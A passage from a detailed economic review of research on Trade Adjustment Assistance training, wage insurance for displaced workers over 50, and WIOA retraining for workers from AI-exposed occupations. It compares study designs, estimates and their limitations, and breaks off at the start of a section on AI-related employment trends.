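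The split between employment and wages is approximate. The $5,867 counts quarters without work as zero. People in the refused group earned about $7,500 per quarter when they worked, and using that figure would lower the wage share to 14 percent. But the $50,000 is net of the early losses. The gains in years 2 to 10 alone come to about $58,700, and comparing Hyman's $33,800 with that amount would raise the wage share to 42 percent. The records also don't include hours worked, so some of the "higher wages" may be longer hours. The evidence that approved workers spent more time employed is therefore stronger than the evidence that their jobs paid better.

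### Why the gains faded

Hyman thinks the courses taught skills that employers wanted at the time but that soon lost value. About 62 percent of TAA trainees took vocational courses, which were typically shorter than a college program. From 2001 to 2007, they most often trained to be computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. New office software plausibly reduced the value of some of this training.

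Hyman also found no effect on formal schooling, which he takes as a sign that TAA gave workers little lasting education. But his data recorded only four levels, from some high school to a college degree, so they could miss a vocational certificate. The Census Bureau had also statistically estimated the level for about five in six workers.

His main evidence comes from comparing states where TAA courses were longer than the median with states where they were shorter. Adding up his yearly estimates gives the following:

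| Years after the decision | Longer courses | Shorter courses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −$13,400 | −$5,000 |
| 2 to 4 | $18,900 | $34,100 |
| 5 to 7 | $26,000 | $21,000 |
| 8 to 9 | $11,700 | $8,500 |
| Total | $43,300 | $58,600 |

Gains came later and held up better in the states with longer courses. But Hyman goes too far in claiming that only the states with shorter courses saw diminishing returns. In the states with longer courses, the yearly gain also fell, from about $9,600 in years 6 and 7 to $5,800 in year 9. The gain was still above zero in both groups in year 9, but his results for the two groups end there, so they don't cover most of the final drop in the full sample, which came in year 10.

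Longer courses did not bring more money overall, either. Workers in states with longer courses lost more at first and were still about $15,000 behind workers in other states after year 9, though that difference may be due to chance. Those states may also have had better colleges or different employers. Other research suggests that longer education can pay off. *Should We Pay Coal Miners to Go to College?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2025) discusses economist Anders Humlum's finding that paying injured workers to attend college brings large returns.

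The gains could also have faded even if no skill lost its value. If approval mainly helped people return to steady work sooner, the gap would close once refused workers found steady work too. In Sweden, workers with shorter notice similarly caught up in pay within two years.

Part of the decline may reflect differences between workers laid off earlier and those laid off later. The earnings records end in 2011, so the estimate for year 10 can include only people whose petitions were decided by 2001, while estimates for earlier years also include people laid off later.

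### New places and new industries

In counties with above-median unemployment, approval also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to work outside the local labor market where they had lost their jobs, and 28 points more likely to work in a different industry.

Those figures match the estimates for year 9. Earlier effects were larger, about 38 points for moving in year 3 and 51 points for changing industry in years 3 and 4. Hyman's draft from two weeks earlier gave 30 and 50 points, so the later draft may report a different year. These effects are large, with wide margins of error. Where unemployment was lower, approval had no clear effect on moving.

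Approved workers also gained almost twice as much in the high-unemployment counties, where most of the sample lived, as in other counties. Hyman concludes that TAA helped people leave places and industries with few openings. He found that the earnings gains came mainly from people who moved or changed industry, though people who chose to do so may have had better prospects anyway. TAA's allowances for moving and distant job searches cannot explain the pattern, because they made up less than 0.1 percent of its spending.

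The missing states are a weakness, because a worker who moved from Pennsylvania to Ohio would disappear from the records. Hyman's main estimates were similar when he used only the West Coast states, which border one another and so probably lose fewer movers.

### Training or income support

Approval gave workers access to both training and longer unemployment benefits, and the comparison between investigators cannot separate their effects. In a typical year, a participant received about $7,500 in training and twice as much in income support. The income support might have helped on its own, by giving people time to wait for a better job or money to move.

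Hyman nevertheless credits the training, because gains lasted longer in states with longer courses, workers moved into new industries, and there was no sign that they kept searching for work long after their benefits ended.

These findings don't separate the effect of training from that of income support. Workers generally had to be in training to receive the extended benefits, so longer courses also meant longer income support. People might change industry because that support let them afford a wider search.

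Other evidence gives Hyman's view some support. In Sweden, extra severance pay lengthened time out of work and did not lead to better-paid jobs. In the 2012 evaluation, people who received only income support fared worse relative to their matched comparison group than trainees did. But the Swedish severance pay did not require training, and the Americans who skipped training included people close to retirement. A firmer answer would require some workers to receive income support without training by chance.

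### What the public got for its money

Hyman estimates that TAA returned between 0 and 9.1 percent a year to society. This is an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the later gains would exactly repay the costs.

The costs include training and the earnings workers gave up. As in the 2012 evaluation, income support payments cancel out for society. But raising the money through taxes discourages some productive activity, and longer benefits may delay some people's return to work. Hyman estimates the cost of delay at 34.5 cents per dollar of benefits. The cost of taxation is harder to estimate, so he assumes it is between 25 and 75 cents per dollar, which produces his range.

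At 25 cents, the costs for each worker are roughly as follows:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two years of training (2 × $6,182 × 1.25) | $15,500 |
| Side effects of two years of benefits (2 × $13,182 × 0.595) | $15,700 |
| Lost earnings in years 0 and 1 | $10,800 |
| Total | $41,900 |

The later gains of $58,700 exceed this total, but they arrive over nine years. These inputs give a return of about 7 percent, slightly below Hyman's 9.1 percent. At 75 cents, his estimate falls to zero. Workers earn a return of 49.5 percent, because their only cost in this calculation is the lost earnings. The extra taxes they pay do not cover what the government spends on them through TAA.

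Hyman calls his range a lower bound, mainly because he counts two full years of TAA spending for every approved worker but averages the gains over all of them, including the many who never took part. If only half took part, the first two costs in the table would fall by half, from about $31,100 to $15,600 per approved worker. TAA may also save public money by keeping some people off disability insurance.

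These arguments are sound, but they do not account for statistical uncertainty. If the true gains were one standard error smaller in every year from 2 to 10, they would total about $25,000, well short of the $41,900. The calculation also leaves out any layoffs that employers made because they knew TAA would support the workers, an effect Hyman considers small. Nor does it count losses to other job seekers if approved workers took jobs that those people would have gotten.

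### Why the 2012 evaluation found a loss

Schochet and colleagues found that TAA left participants about $37,000 behind in earnings after four years, and the wider project estimated a large loss to society. Hyman's results seem to show the opposite, and the most obvious explanation is that he followed workers for longer.

His yearly figures show that the length of the studies explains little of their disagreement about earnings. He counts years from the decision on the petition, which came up to a year after the layoff, so the fourth year after job loss is year 2 or 3 of his earnings table. By then his running total is between a loss of $4,400 and a gain of $4,800, far from a loss of $37,000.

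It does explain much of their disagreement about whether TAA was worth the cost. If Hyman had stopped in year 3, he would have counted later gains of only $15,600 against costs of $41,900, and his study would also have shown a large loss to society.

The 2012 evaluation also reports averages for participants, while Hyman reports averages for everyone approved. In the first two years, participants in the 2012 evaluation fell about $25,700 behind, compared with $10,800 for Hyman's approved workers. The loss per participant would be the same in both studies if about 42 percent of Hyman's workers took part, which is well within the range of estimates. The initial loss per participant may therefore have been similar in the two studies.

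The studies disagree mainly about what happened after people left training, and the same adjustment widens that disagreement. At 42 percent, Hyman's estimates for years 2 and 3 would mean gains of roughly $15,000 and $22,000 per participant, while the 2012 evaluation found a loss of $3,273 in the fourth year.

The recession explains part of the difference between the two results. Hyman's workers lost their jobs over two decades, so many returned to work in a better economy than the participants in the 2012 evaluation did. But allowing for the recession removed the fourth-year loss in that evaluation without revealing a gain, whereas Hyman found a large one.

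The choice of comparison group probably matters more. In Hyman's data, a comparison adjusted for industry shows approved workers earning $964 a year less than refused workers after the layoff. Comparing workers by their investigators' leniency instead shows a gain of $10,256. One likely reason for the difference is that groups with a strong case for TAA had suffered more from trade and already had worse prospects. The 2012 evaluation could have the same problem, because it matched workers displaced by trade with manufacturing workers who had not qualified for TAA. If the trade-displaced workers did have worse prospects, the evaluation's check on eligible nonparticipants is no longer evidence against a large bias.

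That explanation is plausible but unproven. Hyman's estimate also applies only to borderline petitions, not to clear cases such as a factory that obviously closed because of imports. His results did not differ significantly between industries that were more and less open to trade, which suggests that the clear cases may not be very different. Still, some of the gap between the studies could come from differences between the workers they cover, and some from chance.

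The value of TAA training to the average participant therefore remains uncertain. Linking Hyman's data to enrollment records would replace the guess of 42 percent with an actual figure. Estimating his results separately for people laid off just before the recession would show how much of the gap was due to the recession.

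## Wage insurance for trade-displaced workers over 50

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered workers aged 50 and over wage insurance as an alternative to retraining. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age cutoff and found that access to wage insurance got people back to work sooner and saved the government money.

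### How the payments worked

Congress introduced wage insurance as a pilot in 2002 and replaced it with a permanent version in 2009. The permanent version paid half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. Workers had to come from a certified layoff, take a job at a different company and earn no more than $50,000 a year in it. (From 2009 to 2011 the limits were $12,000 and $55,000.)

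The worker whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 gets $5,000 a year and reaches the $10,000 maximum after two years. If the new job paid $30,000, the worker would get $10,000 in the first year and nothing in the second.

The two-year eligibility period began when the worker took a new job or when regular unemployment insurance (UI) ran out, usually after 26 weeks, whichever came first. Someone who took the $40,000 job a year after the layoff would therefore have used up six months of it and get only $7,500.

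Under the pilot, workers had to choose between wage insurance and training. The 2009 rules let them draw TAA's extended unemployment benefits first and switch to wage insurance later, for a shorter period, but they could not switch back. Anyone who accepted a wage insurance payment gave up the income support that made full-time training affordable, though people working at least 20 hours a week could take a TAA course while receiving the payments.

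### Why a subsidy might shorten the job search

Wage insurance pays workers half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. While the payments last, a $30,000 job is worth $40,000 to someone who used to earn $50,000.

In a standard model of job search, wage insurance has two effects. Workers accept lower wages, because turning down a poor offer also means turning down the subsidy, and they search harder, because finding a job is worth more. Both effects shorten the time out of work. Accepting lower wages could leave people in worse-paid jobs after the subsidy ends, but wage offers tend to fall the longer a person is out of work, so a faster return could raise pay. The model alone doesn't determine which effect on pay is larger.

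### Workers on either side of 50

Hyman and colleagues linked TAA petitions to Census earnings records from 24 states and the District of Columbia. Their sample covers 76,500 workers who lost jobs at about 1,000 firms between 2009 and 2013. About 28,000 came from certified layoffs, and the rest came from layoffs that the Department of Labor had refused to certify. Many eligible workers did not know about wage insurance, so the economists kept only about half of the certified petitions, those where they expected relatively high use of the program.

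People laid off at 49 could qualify for wage insurance if they turned 50 before starting a new job. The main estimates therefore leave out workers who were within 18 months of turning 50 when they were laid off.

The rules for disability insurance also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the economists used the refused workers, who could not get wage insurance at any age. Two years after the layoff, outcomes changed at age 50 as follows, in percentage points:

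| | Certified workers | Refused workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share employed | +8.8 | −7.7 | 16.5 |
| Earnings as a share of earlier earnings | +7.0 | −7.1 | 14.1 |

About half of each estimated effect comes from the drop among refused workers, so the estimates depend on the assumption that certified workers would have suffered the same drop without wage insurance. A test at age 55 suggests that they would have. Disability rules loosen again at that age, but access to wage insurance does not change. Certified workers' employment and earnings fell at 55 by about as much as refused workers' had at 50.

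### The size of the effect

Access to wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to about zero after four years. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth gives these figures as percentages, which understates them. Over the four years, workers just too young for the program earned $68,630, and eligible workers earned $18,260 (27 percent) more, not counting the subsidy.

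The earnings estimate depends on the refused workers even more than the employment estimate does. A chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a short summary of the study, shows refused workers over 50 about $14,000 behind those under 50 after four years. Certified workers over 50 must then have been only about $4,000 ahead of younger ones. Most of the estimated $18,260 gain therefore depends on the assumption that, without wage insurance, certified workers over 50 would have responded to the disability rules as the refused workers did and lost a similar amount. The age-55 test makes that assumption reasonable.

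The effect is also large for a program that paid so few people. About half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them received wage insurance, or roughly one eligible worker in eight. Take-up was probably higher in the petitions the economists selected, and the subsidy may have led some people to search harder and find jobs that paid too much to qualify. Even so, the true effect could well be smaller than the main estimate. The economists' estimates range from about $12,000 to $22,000 and rise with predicted take-up, so the gain across all certified layoffs was probably near the lower figure.

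### Faster work, not better jobs

If the subsidy works by getting people to take jobs sooner, it should shorten the time out of work without improving the jobs they find. The data largely show this:

| Outcome | Effect of eligibility | Standard error | Average just under the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of first jobless spell, in quarters | −1.00 | 0.38 | 5.94 |
| Total time without work over four years, in quarters | −1.26 | 0.43 | 7.16 |
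| Found any job within four years | +0.8 points | 2.9 points | 79.9% |
| Earnings in first full quarter of new job | +$338 | $629 | $7,929 |
| Changed industry within four years | −3.7 points | 4.1 points | 69.1% |
| Worked in a different county after four years | +1.0 point | 4.0 points | 58.3% |

Only the first two effects are statistically significant. Eligible workers were no more likely to find a job eventually, but they found one about three months earlier. Most of the difference arose early, among people out of work for only one quarter. There is no sign that wage insurance helped people move into growing industries, which supporters had hoped it would do.

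Hyman and colleagues attribute 65.5 percent of the earnings gain, or about $12,000, to more time employed. That fits the table, since 1.26 extra quarters of work at $8,000 to $10,000 each would bring in $10,000 to $12,500. The remaining third came from higher earnings among people with jobs, mostly in the fourth year. Faster reemployment does not obviously explain why that gain appeared so late. As in Hyman's earlier study, it may partly reflect longer hours rather than higher hourly pay.

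The results also make it less likely that the subsidy steers people into lower-paid work, but they do not rule it out. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a New York Fed blog post by the same economists, reports no decline in earnings or job quality. But the margin of error for first-quarter earnings runs from a loss of about 11 percent to a gain of about 20 percent. The evidence on employers is more precise. Judging by their size, age and industry, the firms that hired eligible workers paid at most 3 percent less than those that hired ineligible workers.

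### Compared with what?

The workers under 50 could still get TAA training and extended benefits, and some were in training while older workers were back in jobs. The study therefore measures what wage insurance adds to TAA. A worker who could otherwise get only regular UI might respond less to wage insurance.

Hyman and colleagues tested this with a simulation. Cutting unemployment benefits from ten quarters to two reduced the effect of wage insurance on time out of work by at most 6.7 percent. However, their model leaves out training and predicts that wage insurance shortens the jobless spell by only about half a quarter, compared with a full quarter in the data. The difference could be due to chance or to younger workers choosing to train.

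If so, the younger workers might catch up later. Hyman's earlier study found that most of the gains from TAA approval came more than three years after the decision, but the wage insurance study stops four years after the layoff. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) followed 2,030 TAA workers in Virginia for longer. Those laid off at 50 to 54 were more likely to have a job in the first three years than those laid off at 45 to 49. After that, the older group's earnings fell slightly below the younger group's as a share of pre-layoff earnings. This is weak evidence against wage insurance, because older workers usually fare worse after a layoff anyway, and the Virginia study did not adjust for the disability rules.

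### How the program could pay for itself

The government paid out subsidies but saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax. The study's figures imply roughly the following for each eligible worker:

| | Effect on the public budget |
|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits saved (1.26 quarters × $5,031) | +$6,300 |
| Extra income and payroll taxes | +$4,500 |
| Wage insurance payments | −$3,000 |
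| Administration | −$100 |
| Net saving | +$7,700 |

The calculation probably overstates the payments because it assumes that everyone who knew about the program, about 53 percent of eligible workers, received $5,600, the average amount among actual recipients.

Economists often compare programs by how much recipients gain for each dollar of net public cost. Hyman and colleagues put this gain at between $0.40 and $1 for most unemployment insurance policies and at $2.70 for TAA training. The ratio does not apply to wage insurance if the program's net cost to the government is negative.

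The largest saving depends on TAA's unusually long benefits, because an earlier return to work saves nothing if the worker's benefits have already run out. With regular UI, this saving would be smaller. The extra taxes alone would still cover the costs if the $18,260 gain is right. If the gain were only the $4,000 seen directly among certified workers, the taxes would come to about $1,000, and the program would break even only with the savings on benefits. Hyman and colleagues report that the program still paid for itself when they left out the refused workers.

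### Low take-up and the trials abroad

Canada tested a more generous subsidy in the 1990s. In the Earnings Supplement Project, a lottery decided which displaced workers in five cities could receive 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay for two years. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $7,500 a year instead of $5,000. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) found only modest effects, but the sample was small and few people received the money.

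One reason was that workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main barrier was failing to find a suitable job in time. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*, by SRDC, a research organization involved in the trial, describes focus groups held about halfway through that period. The workers were eager to return to work and found the offer attractive, but most had concluded that the job market was tough. The US pilot had the same deadline and also reached few people. After Congress dropped the deadline, more than 40 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks to do so.

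A German program for workers aged 50 and over paid half the gap between their old and new wages in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but workers had to apply before starting the new job. Hyman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told some workers about the program. This raised awareness but barely increased take-up, and the estimated effects on employment were too imprecise to be useful.

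The Canadian and German results are therefore weak evidence of how people respond to a subsidy they can easily get. They show that a deadline or an extra application can keep most of the intended workers from getting it.

Severance avoids some of these problems. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, notes that many countries require employers to pay it according to a fixed schedule. Because the amount does not depend on the worker's next wage, severance gives workers no reason to accept a worse-paid job. But it can lengthen the time they spend out of work, as it did in Sweden.

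### A larger program and other workers

Under TAA, employers had little chance to profit from the subsidy. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and states paid the workers directly, generally without the employer's knowledge. If most displaced workers were eligible, employers could offer lower wages and the subsidy would make up part of the cut. For example, if a worker used to earn $50,000 and an employer cut its offer from $40,000 to $38,000, the subsidy would rise from $5,000 to $6,000, so the worker would lose only half of the cut. Subsidized workers might also take jobs that other people would have gotten.

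The results may not carry over to younger or better-educated workers either. They apply to people laid off at about 50, and only 17 percent of the certified workers had a college degree. Hyman and colleagues found no significant differences by education, sex, race or local unemployment, but modest differences would be hard to detect in a sample this size. A 35-year-old might gain more from training because they have more years to benefit from a new occupation. TAA's $50,000 earnings limit would also have excluded many office workers, even after a large pay cut.

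## Retraining for workers from AI-exposed occupations

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered only job losses from trade, so a worker displaced by AI would have to seek retraining under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. WIOA, which replaced the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998, is the main US law for public job training and covers displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss.

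WIOA spends little on each trainee. Its programs for displaced workers and low-income adults serve about 500,000 people a year, according to Jacobs in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. About 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, at a total cost of some $500 million. That is roughly $2,500 per trainee, compared with an average of $13,000 that TAA spent on training in 2021.

### What trainees from exposed occupations earned

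Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, estimated what this training does for people from AI-exposed occupations. AI exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI systems can perform or speed up, and it does not by itself mean that jobs will disappear. The economists used a 2017 score of how well machine learning suits an occupation's tasks, and counted occupations that scored above the median as highly exposed. Trainees from the most exposed fifth of occupations had most often been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks.

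The records cover about 1.67 million periods of training under WIA and WIOA that ended between 2012 and 2023. Only 22 percent have complete occupation codes, and the final sample contains 108,215. The economists matched each trainee with someone who received only job search help, left the program in the same year, and came from a similar occupation with similar exposure to AI. They also tried to match on age, sex, schooling and location.

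The table shows how much more the trainees earned than their matches in the three quarters after the program, in 2010 dollars. The first two rows group the trainees by their old occupation, and the last two group the same people by the occupation they were training for.

| Trainees | Earlier pay per quarter | Gain per quarter | Gain as a share of earlier pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| From highly exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
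| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aiming at highly exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aiming at less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

Hyman and colleagues report that trainees who aimed at highly exposed work gained $1,039, 29 percent less than the $1,466 gained by trainees who came from exposed occupations. Many trainees belong to both groups. Those who aimed at highly exposed work also gained 54 percent less than those who aimed at less exposed work. But trainees chose their own targets, and those who aimed at exposed work had earned more beforehand, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference.

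These gains do not subtract the earnings people gave up to train. Trainees from highly exposed occupations stayed in the program about 1.9 quarters longer than their matches. If they earned nothing during that time while their matches earned the old wage, training cost them about $20,800, and the later gain would take about 14 quarters to offset that. Some trainees worked while enrolled, so the cost was probably lower.

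A gain of about $5,900 a year looks surprisingly large for an investment of roughly $23,000, including a $2,500 voucher. That is a return of about 25 percent a year for as long as the gain lasts, compared with about 7 percent for ordinary schooling. Either these courses were exceptionally good value or the trainees already had better prospects than their matches. Caseworkers help decide who may train, which Hyman and colleagues think makes selection more random, but caseworkers might also favor the applicants most likely to succeed. Among people from highly exposed occupations, 30 percent of trainees had a job when they entered the program, compared with 20 percent of their matches.

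Most of the gains came in recent years, when employers were short of workers. A revised version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, with data to 2024, finds that the gain for people from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. It attributes the increase mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations. The earlier version suggests that a training certificate counts for more when employers have to consider people they would normally pass over. If so, training would do less for workers laid off because of AI when few employers are hiring. However, Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found signs that such programs work better in weak labor markets.

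Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that the average trainee ended up earning at least as much as their match, in work at least as exposed to AI. This is weak evidence that people can retrain for AI-related work. If chance alone decided how trainees compared with their matches, trainees would earn more in about half of occupations, do more exposed work in about half, and do both in about a quarter. Among highly exposed occupations, only 21 to 23 percent are retrainable.

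An "AI retrainable" worker is also not necessarily safe from AI. Legal occupations rank highest on this measure. Paralegals, the largest group among them, often became insurance claims clerks, whose work the economists presume machines could do. Customer service representatives tended to move away from such work, into physical jobs such as truck driving.

### An index of pay and routine work

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, a study published by Google DeepMind, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) asked whether the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) moved people into work that was harder to automate. They used more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and measured automation risk by how routine a job is, because computers and industrial robots have mostly taken over tasks that follow fixed rules.

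The study's Retrainability Index combines three changes between a person's old job and new one:

Index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental tasks − 0.25 × change in routine manual tasks

Each change can range from −1 to 1. The index is zero if nothing changes and positive if pay rises or the work becomes less routine. The average score was 0.05, and almost all of it came from pay:

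0.5 × 0.11 − 0.25 × 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.05

The two task terms are positive, so the average participant's work became very slightly more routine. About 27 percent of participants with usable records returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Many of the others moved to jobs about as routine as the ones they had left.

Participants who trained did somewhat better. Their pay score was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for other participants. Routine mental tasks became less common in the work of 39 percent of trainees, and routine manual tasks in the work of 29 percent, compared with about 22 percent of other participants. The difference between 22 and 39 percent is substantial, though Jacobs and Canedy call the increase slight. Trainees' work still became more routine on average, especially in its manual tasks. Truck driving probably contributed to this, since it was the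 most common occupation after training and employed 16 percent of trainees.

These results are weaker evidence about retraining than the total of 23 million records suggests. Only about 5 percent of participants trained, and most of the rest got lighter help such as job matching and career advice. The index by occupation is available for only about 230,000 records, or 1 percent, and the study's figures imply that more than a third of these come from Mississippi. The index also leaves out people with no recorded earnings after the program, who probably fared worst, so it is likely to overstate WIOA's benefits.

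### How a rebound can look like a gain

WIOA may also have caused little of the rise in pay. People tend to seek help when their earnings are unusually low, and many people's earnings would have recovered without the program. Economists call the drop in earnings before a program the Ashenfelter dip.

In an invented example, a worker normally earns $10,000 a quarter. Her employer cuts her hours and then her job, so over the next three quarters she earns $8,000, $5,000 and $2,000, an average of $5,000. She takes a course that teaches her nothing useful and then finds a job at $8,500. Two other workers averaged $5,000 over the same period and took no course:

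| | Average before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, after a bad spell | $5,000 | $8,500 | +$3,500 |
| Untrained worker, after the same bad spell | $5,000 | $8,500 | +$3,500 |
| Untrained worker with steady low pay | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The trainee's pay has risen by $3,500, or 70 percent, although it is still $1,500 below normal and the course had no effect. Comparing her with the steady low earner wrongly credits the course with the full $3,500, even though the two had the same average past pay. Only the comparison with someone who had the same bad spell gives the correct estimate of zero.

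Jacobs and Canedy found some evidence of such a rebound. Trainees had earned only about half as much as other participants before entering the program, so they had more room to recover. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers matched them with people who had not trained but were similar in past pay and other traits. Training lowered the index by only 0.009.

A rebound is less likely to explain the gains that Hyman and colleagues found. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $11,020, $11,140 and $10,690 in the three quarters before they entered the program, and the workers matched to them earned $11,020, $11,310 and $10,810. If one group was due for a recovery, the other probably was too. But three quarters of earnings could miss an earlier fall in pay that affected only one group.

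### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies measure safety differently, so they seem to disagree about whether people move to safer work. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver leaves a job that AI can largely do for one that it mostly cannot, at least until self-driving trucks are common. The move lowers the worker's AI exposure but may well increase the amount of routine manual work. Hyman and colleagues would count it as a move to safer work, while under the Retrainability Index the change in tasks could count as a step backward. Exposure is the more relevant measure for AI that does office work, although Jacobs and Canedy are right that it doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive.

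One study finds a 13 percent gain in pay from training and the other finds a slight loss, but the results may be consistent. The loss is in an index that combines pay with how routine a person's work is, and the study does not report the matched effect on pay alone. Suppose quarterly pay in the records ranges from $100 to $30,000. Because the index measures pay on a roughly logarithmic scale, a 13 percent raise would move a person up that scale by only about 0.02, and half of that, 0.01, would count toward the index. Before matching, trainees' work became more routine than other participants' by 0.01 for mental tasks and 0.05 for manual tasks, which would lower the index by 0.015. The index would then fall slightly even though pay had risen by 13 percent.

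The two studies' trainees also had very different earnings before the program. Jacobs and Canedy's figures imply that the typical trainee in 2023 had earned about $2,600 a quarter. Trainees in the other study had earned about $10,000 a quarter, partly because its main results include only people with earnings in every quarter before and after the program.

The trends over time are harder to reconcile. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains from 2022 to 2024, while Jacobs and Canedy found that the pay score fell from 0.15 in 2020 to 0.01 in 2023. These findings could both be right if trainees did well but the far larger group who received only other help did not. Changes in which states report occupation codes could also have affected the trends, since both studies rely on the minority of records that include them.

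### What a randomized trial found

In both studies, the people who trained might have done better even without training. The largest US trial of these services avoided that problem by assigning the services at random. It enrolled more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centers between November 2011 and April 2013, according to Mathematica, which led the evaluation. The trial's 28 local areas were also chosen at random, so the results apply to the programs nationwide.

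One group could use only basic services, such as information about job openings. A second could also get what WIA called intensive services, such as one-on-one help from staff in finding a job. The third could get all of this and, if eligible, WIA-funded training.

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2015) estimates that one-on-one help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over the follow-up period, or 7 to 20 percent, depending on the source of the earnings data. If trainees in Hyman and colleagues' study got more attention from caseworkers than people who received only job search help, some of the 13 percent gain in that study may come from the attention rather than the course.

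In *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Jacobs (2025) reports that adding access to training did not raise earnings or employment within 30 months, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. Wilson (2019) argues in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA* that the WIA trial reached no conclusion on vocational courses. That post was written for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more spending on training.

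The trial's design gives Wilson's view some support. The trial randomized access to WIA funding, not training itself, so people without access could still pay for a course in other ways, and many people with access never took one. Suppose access raised the share who trained from 30 to 40 percent, and each extra trainee gained $1,500 a quarter. The group's average earnings would rise by only $150 a quarter, which is hard to detect even in a large trial. The follow-up also lasted just 30 months, so it included time that trainees spent in class but little of any later gain.

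The trial also took place in a weak economy. In its final report, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) say that the results might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding, but probably still apply under WIOA. The trial is therefore good evidence for one-on-one help, but it gives little reason to think that a well-chosen course is worthless.

### The average course and the better ones

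Jacobs sees this record as a reason to be skeptical of retraining as a response to AI. He also cites the earlier trial of the Job Training Partnership Act, which he says found no significant gains. But the 2012 TAA evaluation cites the same trial as an example of gains that appeared within 30 months, so the trial supports his view less than he suggests.

His other arguments concern AI more directly. There may be too few good jobs to retrain for, and some people, especially those close to retirement, may be unable or unwilling to start again. Training providers already struggle to predict which skills employers will want, and AI makes this harder because nobody knows which occupations it will change next. A person could spend a year training for a job that AI can do by the time they finish.

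Average estimates of retraining's effect combine courses with very different returns. Among displaced workers in Washington State who went to community college, Jacobson and colleagues found that a year of courses in technical vocational subjects, math or science raised earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while other courses raised them little or not at all. The workers chose their own courses, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each kind. Still, the gap is large enough that the kind of course probably matters more than whether a worker trains at all.

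WIOA training often leads to less promising work. Jacobs cites research by David Deming and colleagues that found about 40 percent of trainees were preparing for low-wage support jobs, mostly in health care. Nursing assistants, one of the most common choices, earn less than $25,000 a year. Trainees also must choose among about 75,000 programs with little information for comparing their results. Still, health care may be a reasonable choice for a displaced office worker if the course leads to better jobs. Hyman and colleagues found that nursing assistants who trained often became registered nurses, with higher pay and about the same exposure to AI.

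Longer courses may need more time to pay off than most studies cover. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) followed laid-off workers who enrolled in college, including some with WIA funding, more than half of whom had worked in manufacturing. The path of enrollees' earnings suggested that the gains might keep growing after the study ended. In Hyman's study of TAA, gains lasted longer in states with longer courses, though people there also lost more earnings at first.

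Training tied to employers also seems to work better than the average course. Sector programs prepare people for jobs in a single industry that is hiring. Jacobs calls the evidence on them "overwhelmingly positive" but doubts the results would hold on a larger scale. These programs may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

Apprenticeships raised the index the most in Jacobs and Canedy's matched comparison, by 0.038, but that estimate comes from only 1,483 pairs. Apprentices were younger than other participants, averaging 28 compared with 37, and more of them already had a job. An apprenticeship is a paid job, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of being hired. Workers do gain from being hired, but that depends on employers offering places, and only about 2 percent of WIOA training involves an apprenticeship.

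### Trainees and the wider exposed workforce

Many workers whom AI could displace differ from the people in these studies. The trainees had earned about $40,000 a year, and only 35 percent of those from highly exposed occupations had a college degree. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 300 occupations by how well their workers could cope with changing jobs. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-median ratings.

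That rating is a prediction based on workers' characteristics, not on what happened to people who lost their jobs. The Chicago Fed found that graduates' long-term losses, as a share of pay, were twice those of people without a degree, so graduates may have more pay to recover even if they find new work more easily. A $2,500 voucher is unlikely to make up for losses that large.

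## How AI job loss differs from plant closings and import competition

Nearly all the estimates so far describe people who lost a job. But the clearest change in employment that economists have linked to AI is that firms are hiring fewer young people for office work. Most experienced workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs. How well the earlier findings apply to AI depends partly on whether that pattern lasts.

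### What has happened to employment so far

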